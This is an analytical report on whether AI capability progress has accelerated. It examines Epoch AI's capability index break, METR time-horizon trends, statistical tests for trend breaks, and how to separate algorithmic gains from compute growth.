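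The three positive results also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. They aren't independent confirmations, since many of the same leading models determine all three. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim about work inside companies. He argues that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict. His evidence covers only a few months at one company and concerns the pace in 2026 rather than a break in 2024, but it is a reason not to treat the benchmark slopes as the pace of improvement in all kinds of work.

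### The April 2024 break in the ECI

In a separate analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a single break in the ECI without sorting the models into types. It extended the index back to December 2021 by accepting some older models with fewer benchmark results. It then selected the 17 models that had set a new record and fitted two line segments that must meet at the break, which allows a change in slope but no jump in level. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one with the smallest total squared error.

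The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to an acceleration of 90%. Epoch also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, with the break in October 2024.

Epoch tested how firm these figures were by resampling the data at random, with some models repeated and others missing, and refitting the line each time. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one and 1.3 to 3.1 for their ratio. The break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

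Epoch also compared the broken line with a single straight one using AIC and BIC, two standard measures of fit that include a penalty for extra parameters. The broken line had the better (lower) score on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a break. Across 2,000 resampled datasets, the broken line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. These results are fairly good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence that it changed suddenly, because the analysis didn't compare the broken line with a smooth exponential curve.

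The break also comes too early for reasoning models to be the obvious explanation. Even the end of its interval, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before the release of o1-preview. The requirement that the segments meet probably explains some of the early timing, because a line that can't jump in September has to start climbing sooner to reach the higher scores. But models without reasoning training were also improving quickly by then. In Epoch's September 2026 scores, the highest score among them rose from 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 134.3 for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, a gain of 6.7 points in just over six months.

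One date in the older data looks doubtful. Epoch listed Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but its later table lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Any error matters little, because replacing that record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points in June moves the best-fitting break to about early May and leaves slopes of roughly 8 points a year before it and 16 after.

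### GPT-4's long lead and the size of the acceleration

Two of the records seem hard to reconcile with 8 points a year before the break. GPT-4 scored 125.80 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.25 in April 2024. The yearly gain is

$$\frac{127.25 - 125.80}{392/365} \approx 1.35 \text{ points}$$

Some comparisons may use 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo, which comes from the later edition of the index. That edition also raised GPT-4's score, to 126.2. Combining GPT-4's earlier score of 125.8 with 127.6 gives 1.7 points a year, but this mixes two editions of a scale that shifts slightly whenever Epoch refits it. The pace is below 2 points a year on any of these figures.

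Epoch's slope is higher because its line starts fifteen months before GPT-4 and follows the overall trend of the records. The table lists the seven records up to the break. The last column comes from refitting the line to Epoch's 17 records, which reproduces Epoch's published slopes.

| Model | Release | ECI | Confidence interval | Height of fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.03 | 82.3–109.5 | 110.0 |
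| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.02 | 89.1–116.2 | 110.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 109.97 | 93.9–127.2 | 111.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.62 | 104.3–122.2 | 112.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.80 | 114.6–132.7 | 120.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.57 | 118.3–131.0 | 128.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.25 | 116.7–129.5 | 129.4 |

The highest score rose by 14.6 points in the 14 weeks between Gopher and GPT-3.5, and by another 7.2 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 then held the top score for 352 days, the longest run on the index according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), until Claude 3 Opus passed it by less than a point. The fitted line lies about 5 points below GPT-4 and 2 points above GPT-4 Turbo. Between the two models' release dates, the line rises by almost 9 points, while the highest score rose by 1.45.

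Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo measures only the pace after an unusually large advance, so dividing 15.5 by 1.35 would give an implausible elevenfold acceleration. Epoch AI's longer baseline includes both the advance and the pause that followed, but it relies on the least certain scores in the data. Gopher's interval is 27 points wide, and Epoch urges caution with any ECI estimate from before 2023.

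The same 17 records show how much the choice of baseline matters. Keeping the break at 8 April 2024 and leaving out the oldest models gives these slopes:

| First model in the data | Points a year before the break | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023. That seems right about the existence of a speed-up, but not about its size, which grows when those models are left out. The later slope barely changes from row to row, but the earlier one falls by two thirds, and in the last row it depends mainly on three models. The data therefore support the recent pace of about 15 points a year much better than the "90% faster" estimate.

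Scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, but GPT-4's long lead also lowers the second figure, because that line starts with GPT-4. A line through the eight non-reasoning records from GPT-4 Turbo onwards rises by about 11 points a year. Starting there biases the slope upwards, because GPT-4 Turbo came at the end of the pause. Even so, reasoning models may have added much less to an already faster trend than the gap between 14 and 6 suggests.

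### Steady growth since the break, with one exception

In the public ECI data up to August 2026, growth has been roughly steady at the higher rate. Epoch AI describes the reasoning frontier as advancing linearly, and comparing growth before and after GPT-5 supports this. GPT-5 is a fair place to divide the series because it lies almost exactly on the fitted line. The record score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from then to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

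By mid-August 2026, no model in Epoch's table had passed Fable 5's 162.5 points. The fitted line had reached 164.5, with a 90% prediction interval of 161.2 to 169.9. The record was slightly below the trend, with no sign of an upward bend. Epoch didn't repeat its comparison of eight curves for this update, so it hasn't ruled out a gradual acceleration. On 4 November 2026, it replaced the statistical method behind the index with a Bayesian one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. All the slopes given here come from the older method.

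The main evidence of a further acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Globaia notes.

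In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the released models alone could reflect a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't easily check this argument. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of the report and that this made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

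Epoch's public scores show how Anthropic could speed up while the overall frontier kept its pace. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year up to Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. Part of this was catching up with competitors, since Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind the overall record when it came out and Fable 5 set a new one. The later rate also depends on the end point, and falls to 18 points a year if measured to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, which scored slightly below Fable 5.

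## Why trends fitted mainly to data after 2023 are fragile

Most of the evidence for a recent speed-up comes from models released since GPT-4 in March 2023, and even the longer series contain few earlier points. To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, an analyst needs each model's training compute, a measure of its ability and its release date. As Epoch AI points out, only the date is easy to get. Companies have kept the training compute of most closed models secret since 2024. Benchmarks that could rank models from 2020 no longer separate the leading models, and many older models have no scores on the newer tests.

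Researchers often cannot fill these gaps afterwards. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, but it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets models use tools, so METR carried over their old estimates. Those three are the only models from before 2023 in the new trend.

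### How the start date changes METR's trend

METR published doubling times for three start dates, on both the old and new tasks. The last column converts a doubling time of $d$ days into a yearly growth factor, $2^{365/d}$.

| Models released from | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 7× |
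| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17× |

These are growth rates of the time horizon, not of algorithmic efficiency. METR gives no uncertainty interval for the trend since 2024, although that trend is the fastest and is fitted to the fewest models.

Either a real acceleration or a pause just before the later start dates would produce this pattern. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 214 minutes. Measured from the March version to GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 148 days, or grew 5.5× a year. Measured from the November version, it doubled every 109 days, or grew about 10× a year, even though the starting horizon was almost the same.

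The choice of tasks matters as much. On METR's old tasks, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, so the horizon doubled every 159 days, compared with every 109 days on the new tasks. To make the new set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It thinks the new set has a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

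Shorter windows produce even faster growth estimates. METR's original report suggested that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that only six data points supported this. After METR added two more models in February 2026, the blogger akimakimov published independent fits in *AGI Progress Journal*, with a doubling time of 100 days for the leading models since 2024 and 45.5 days for those of the previous six months. The second figure would mean growth of about 260× a year.

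Trends fitted to a long window can mislead too. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a record of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already about 12 hours. If the pace has changed, including older data makes the estimated pace too slow, so the 196-day estimate isn't necessarily safer.

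### Measurement errors that tilt the line

Errors in measured horizons distort the doubling time when they affect new models differently from old ones. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, because it adds the same constant to the logarithm of each horizon.

METR made one of these until March 2026. It estimates a model's horizon $h$ by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths $t$:

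$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure unintentionally penalised large values of $\beta$, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which steepened the trend. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This has only a small effect on the trend. Taking 20% off GPT-5's horizon and leaving GPT-4's unchanged would lengthen the doubling time from 109 to 115 days.

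The task suite's limits are a bigger problem. It has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The strongest models now fail so few tasks that it is hard to tell where their success rate drops to 50%.

METR demonstrated this fragility by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. In the original results, a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it fell to 50% success at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the original estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, and almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks.

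Task lengths are also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new suite and estimated the rest. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the most capable models. METR's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but would make little difference for models before Opus 4.5. By May 2026, METR had warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

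Evidence suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic timing error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and recent growth too slow. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone involved in METR's testing said that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share, so differences between models are generally significant even when their intervals are wide.

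The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. This makes going from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easier range between late 2023, with GPT-4, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes. The unevenness probably exaggerates the trend since 2024, but it can't account for all of it. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon still doubled every 89 days measured to GPT-5, or every 113 days measured to Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

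Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this objection applies to every measure of AI ability, because none has the equal intervals that a claim about acceleration needs. An analyst can at least check whether the speed-up appears on several scales built in different ways.

### One jump in a short window

If efficiency again grows 3× a year (0.477 orders of magnitude), but the one tenfold jump now comes halfway through the data, some of that jump will show up as faster growth in a straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency.

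To find out how much, let the observations spread evenly over $T$ years and measure time $t$ from the midpoint. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the series with time, divided by the variance of time. Steady growth contributes its own slope, so only the jump needs working out. It is a series equal to 0 before the midpoint and $h$ orders of magnitude after it:

$$\text{Var}(t) = \frac{T^2}{12}, \qquad \text{Cov} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^{T/2} h\,t\,dt = \frac{hT}{8}$$

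$$\text{extra slope} = \frac{hT/8}{T^2/12} = \frac{1.5\,h}{T}$$

For a tenfold jump, $h = 1$:

| Length of window | Extra slope | Total slope | Fitted yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.50 | 0.977 | 9.5× |
| 5 years | 0.30 | 0.777 | 6.0× |
| 10 years | 0.15 | 0.627 | 4.2× |

The underlying rate is 3× in every row. Comparing only the first and last points would give a rate of about 6.5× over three years, so least squares makes the distortion worse.

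A jump distorts the fitted slope less if it comes near either end of the window. If it comes a fraction $u$ of the way through, it adds $6u(1-u)h/T$ to the slope, which is largest at the midpoint. In a window from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the first reasoning models arrived 57% of the way through, close to the midpoint. If they brought a one-off gain of about tenfold, as one estimate suggests, a line fitted to those three years would have a slope of 9.3× a year even if the underlying rate had not changed.

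The remedy is to let the fitted line jump at a stated date, but in a short series this loses a lot of precision. A jump at the midpoint doubles the standard error of the slope, because each half of the data has to determine the slope separately. With the same number of models a year and the same scatter, the standard error over ten years is about one sixth of that over three.

### Compute that rises with the date

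If training compute grew at a perfectly constant rate, no regression could tell its effect from that of better algorithms. Suppose scores rise by 10.8 points a year while training compute grows fourfold. The implied rate of algorithmic progress depends on $k$, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds:

| Assumed $k$ | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 3× a year |
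| 8 points | 5.6× a year |
| 6 points | 16× a year |

All three fit the scores equally well. A regression estimates $k$ from real models' departures from the compute trend. A correlation of 0.9 between the date and the logarithm of compute makes the standard errors 2.3 times what they would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.97 makes them about four times as large. Estimating $k$ from families of models that share a training recipe solves this problem.

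### Laboratories with different algorithms

Departures from the compute trend are useful only if they are unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the two are probably related, because laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

His target is the 2012–2023 estimate from Ho and colleagues, whose formula makes efficiency depend only on the date. It assumes, in effect, that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill adds a term $\epsilon$ for how much better or worse a laboratory is than that year's average. Looking only at the amount of training data $D$, prediction error $L$ becomes

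$$\ln L = \ln b - \beta \ln D - \beta_y (t - t_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

The rate of progress is $\beta_y/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how much more data helps. The regression leaves out $\epsilon$, the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, because nobody observes it. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, the regression will underestimate $\beta$ and overestimate the rate of progress. If they use more data, it will overestimate $\beta$ and underestimate the rate.

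Whitfill thinks both are possible. Good data engineering may go together with good algorithms, but a laboratory that is already ahead has less reason to gather more data. His formula for the bias can be written as

$$\text{bias} = -(g + g_D)\,\frac{c}{v + c}$$

where $g$ is the true rate, $g_D$ is the growth rate of dataset size and $c$ is the covariance between $\ln D$ and $\epsilon$. The remaining term, $v$, is the variation in $\ln D$ after removing its trend over time. The formula holds as long as $v + c$ is positive.

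With invented values of $g = 1.1$ (3× a year), $g_D = 0.9$, $c = -0.2$ and $v = 1$, the regression estimates 5× a year. Lowering $v$ to 0.5 raises the estimate to 11×. The bias therefore gets worse when data and date rise closely together, which makes the two problems hard to treat separately.

Whitfill ran a simulation using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, with the true rate set at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

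His most quoted figure comes from a simpler comparison. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Using the larger value makes estimated progress about nine times slower, so an eight-month halving time would become six years, or progress of about 12% a year.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The formulas in Whitfill's appendix also suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. A bias large enough to reduce $\beta$ from 0.37 to 0.04 would also raise the estimate of $\beta_y$, which is only about 0.04, by about $0.33\,g_D$. If datasets grew by more than roughly 12% a year, as they surely did, the true $\beta_y$ would have to be negative, meaning that algorithms were getting worse.

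A rate of 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with the 2–5× a year implied by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. The general objection is still valid, but ninefold is a poor estimate of the correction.

A change in the selection would be especially troublesome for a claim of acceleration. If a shortage of chips after 2023 led some laboratories to use less compute and better methods, the estimated rate of progress could rise even if the true rate did not change. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The alternative is to find an event that changed a laboratory's compute but not its algorithms, such as a delayed delivery of chips. Giving each developer its own starting level in the regression is easier, but it removes only the differences between developers that stay constant over time.

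### Record-setting models and release frequency

Many of these trends are fitted only to models that set a new record. A slow period produces few records, so it can have little effect on the fitted line. Models whose scores are too high by chance are also more likely to set a record and be included.

More frequent releases can also raise the best score when the typical model hasn't improved. Suppose companies release 5 models one year and 20 the next, and in both years scores are normally distributed around the same average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will be, on average, about 3.5 points above that average in the first year and 5.6 in the second, so the frontier will appear to rise by about 2 points.

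The set of models a trend covers can also change. METR asks readers not to treat its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. In early September 2026, its tracker still lacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others. An analyst can test for these effects by refitting the trend to all models, or to each company's main releases, as Epoch AI did.

Methods that track the compute needed to reach a fixed score have a further selection problem. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold with the choice of score. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to matter less. If the score is hard, those models might need almost unlimited compute to reach it, which makes nearly all the improvement look algorithmic.

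### Searching for a break date

The simplest formal test for a break is Chow's. It compares the total squared error of a single line, $S_1$, with the total for separate lines before and after a chosen date, $S_2$. With $n$ observations,

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

In a large sample, a value above about 3 is significant at the 5% level, but only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Trying many dates and reporting the best one makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

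Andrews's test allows for the search by calculating the statistic at every date except those near the ends of the series and comparing the largest value with a higher threshold, about 6 instead of 3 in the standard case. The Bai–Perron method handles several breaks. It finds the best dates for one break, then two, then three, and tests whether each extra break improves the fit enough to justify including it. Both methods need a reasonable number of observations on each side of a break, but the usual minimum of 15% of the data is only three models in a series of 17 records.

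Epoch AI also searched for the date of its April 2024 break. The published AIC scores correspond to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 9.2. A change of slope at a date fixed in advance would need only 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level. When the date is searched for, Andrews's standard threshold for one changing parameter is just under 9, so the break passes narrowly. But that threshold wasn't designed for a trend through 17 points.

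Simulation is a better remedy for a series this short. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series from a straight line with realistic scatter, runs the full search for a break on each, and counts how often it finds one as large as the break in the real data. If the errors in the real data are correlated from one model to the next, the simulated errors should be too, because a run of related errors can look like a change of slope.

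A real break in trend can also go undetected in a short series, as may have happened with WeirdML. Suppose a series has eight models in the 18 months before a known break date and eight in the 18 months after it, and efficiency scatters around its trend by a factor of about 1.4. The rate of efficiency improvement would have to rise from 3× to about 9× a year for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration.

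### The same series as the start of a plateau

A short, steep series can also support a forecast that growth will slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models from METR's original data, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Such a curve rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. Their best fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

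They also offered an explanation using a second model, in which ability is the product of a base component and a reasoning component, each with its own S-curve. As the base component slows, the new reasoning component keeps overall growth looking exponential. In their fit, the two inflection points fall in November 2024 and June 2026. On this view, exponential progress continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

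The difference in error is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it looks. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the latest models account for most of the total. Missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% adds 190 to the total squared error, while predicting double GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. The S-curve also has three parameters while the exponential has two, and both were scored on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

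METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. For a curve with ceiling $K$, growth rate $r$ and inflection date $t_0$, the early part is approximately

$$h(t) \approx K e^{r(t - t_0)}$$

This expression stays the same if the ceiling doubles and the inflection point comes one doubling time later. Early data therefore can't show which of the two curves is right.

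Later models test the simple S-curve more directly, because its ceiling is exactly twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were about 100 minutes on METR's old tasks, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a similar increase would put the ceiling at just over five hours. METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Only the combination of METR's corrections that lowers the estimate most, to 5 hours 9 minutes, brings it down to the ceiling. The simple S-curve therefore probably failed within months.

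The two-part model is harder to dismiss because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a revised set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though only a few months of data are relevant.

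### Checks to report with any claimed acceleration

A reader can judge a claim of acceleration much better if the analyst publishes:

1. the growth rate and its interval for every reasonable start date, including dates just before and just after GPT-4;
2. the size of any jump separately from the change in slope, with the reason for choosing the date;
3. the results after removing each model, and then each developer, in turn;
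4. the same fit on record-setting models and on all models, and on at least two measures of ability;
5. the correlation between compute and date, with the rate of algorithmic progress under several values of $k$;
6. the false-alarm rate of the whole break search on simulated series with no break, and the smallest acceleration the real data could reliably detect;
7. dated forecasts from each curve that fits about equally well, including one that flattens, for comparison with models not yet released.

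## Separating better algorithms from more compute and data

Capability scores can start rising faster because training compute grows faster, because algorithms improve faster, or because each gain in effective compute starts to add more points. Analysts credit algorithms with any gains that compute doesn't explain, so any compute they fail to count gets counted as algorithmic progress, $g_A$.

### The growth accounting

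If ability follows $C = k \log_{10}(A \times F)$, and training compute and efficiency grow by factors of $f_F$ and $f_A$ in a year, the score rises by

$$\Delta C = k\,(\log_{10} f_F + \log_{10} f_A)$$

As an illustration, take compute growth of 5× a year and efficiency growth of 3×. Effective compute then grows 15×, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Now let the score rise 90% faster, as the ECI did after April 2024 on Epoch AI's estimate, with $k$ and compute growth unchanged. Efficiency would have to grow by

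$$f_A = \frac{15^{1.9}}{5} \approx \frac{172}{5} \approx 34$$

In log rates, $g_A$ rises from 1.10 to 3.54. For scores to improve 90% faster, algorithmic progress must more than triple its pace, because compute growth accounted for about 60% of the scores' earlier rate of improvement and is assumed to account for none of the increase.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one of them:

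| Change to the illustration | Efficiency growth needed |
|---|---|
| None | 34× a year |
| Scores rise 1.3 times as fast instead of 1.9 | 6.8× |
| Scores rise 3.1 times as fast | 885× |
| Compute growth slows from 5× to 2× | 86× |
| Compute growth rises from 5× to 10× | 17× |
| $k$ rises by 30% | 10× |
| Efficiency was already growing 10× a year | 338× |

The ratios of 1.3 and 3.1 are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the acceleration, so the speed-up could be anything from modest to implausibly large because of uncertainty about the scores alone.

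A rate of 34× a year is possible, since Anson Ho's 80% interval for recent progress reaches 50×. But it would let a developer match a two-year-old model with about 1/1,200 of the original training compute. Ho finds even 10× a year hard to reconcile with the changes inside the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses newer forms of several components and a mixture-of-experts design, which processes each piece of text with only some of the model's parameters. It's difficult to see how such changes add up to a factor of a million, let alone the factor of roughly a billion that 34× a year would imply.

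A remainder this large is a reason to check the assumptions before concluding that algorithms have improved dramatically. The compute figure may be incomplete, or developers may have raised $k$, for example by training on material that more closely resembles the benchmark questions.

### Frontier training compute since 2023

The public record up to 2025 doesn't show faster growth in training compute, which would be the simplest explanation. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, or growth of about 3.2× a year between the two releases.

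GPT-4.5 also provides a check on $k$. tmychow predicted how much it should gain over GPT-4 from ten times the compute, using the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. These models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the differences between them mostly reflect compute because methods had little time to improve. tmychow found that GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted or slightly better. The model nevertheless disappointed many people, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how its release strengthened doubts about scaling. Both the result and the disappointment make sense if pre-training was still giving its usual return while reasoning training had begun to deliver gains for much less compute.

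GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. The exact figures are uncertain, but the explanation is that OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

If both comparisons are right, OpenAI's training compute grew less than tenfold in the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or less than 2.6× a year. The ECI rose by 24 points over the same period. The growth rates in the illustration, combined with Epoch AI's earlier slope of 8.3 points a year, give a $k$ of about 7 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A rise of 24 points therefore corresponds to 3.4 orders of magnitude. Training compute accounts for at most one of these, which leaves efficiency growth of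 at least 10× a year. This estimate depends on the 3× assumed for the earlier period, so it can't prove an acceleration, but it shows that slower compute growth increases the share of the gain attributed to efficiency.

For 2026, outsiders have little more than guesses. One in *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It starts from 300 megawatts of chips that can together perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second, and assumes three months of training at 40% of full speed:

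$$4 \times 10^{20} \times 0.4 \times 7.9 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27}$$

The calculation assumes values for power, duration and utilisation. It also assumes that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the 16-bit numbers common in earlier training. If Mythos used 10^27 FLOP, compute would have grown roughly 8× a year since Grok-3, which used just over 10^26. If Mythos used half as much, growth would be about 4× a year. The long-run trend of about 5× a year falls between these rates, so estimates for the 2026 models are still too uncertain to show whether compute growth has changed.

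The supply of AI hardware shows no sign of faster growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. At that rate, the compute used in training runs can grow fivefold a year only if the runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips.

### What reasoning models gained, and from what

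Reasoning models break the usual accounting because they improved greatly with little extra training. OpenAI's o1 did far better than its probable predecessor, GPT-4o, on tests of mathematics and science. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg suggest that the early reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. They expressed the improvement as the extra pre-training that would have had the same effect:

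1. Collect the scores and pre-training compute of ordinary models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts pre-training compute into an expected score on a benchmark.
3. Take the reasoning model's score and find the compute at which the curve reaches it.
4. Divide by the training compute of the corresponding ordinary model.

The steepness of the curve matters a great deal. Write $p$ for the share of correct answers and let

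$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = c + d \log_{10} F$$

In a hypothetical example, the ordinary model scores 50% and the reasoning model scores 75%, so the left-hand side rises from 0 to 1.10. If $d$ is 1.15, the gain is 0.96 orders of magnitude, or 9×. The same scores give a gain of 24× if $d$ is 0.8 and 5× if $d$ is 1.6.

Ho and Berg found that o1 at its high-effort setting showed a gain of about 9× over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The gains on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, another set of competition problems, were of the same order. Anthropic's was the only other model family with enough data, and Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×.

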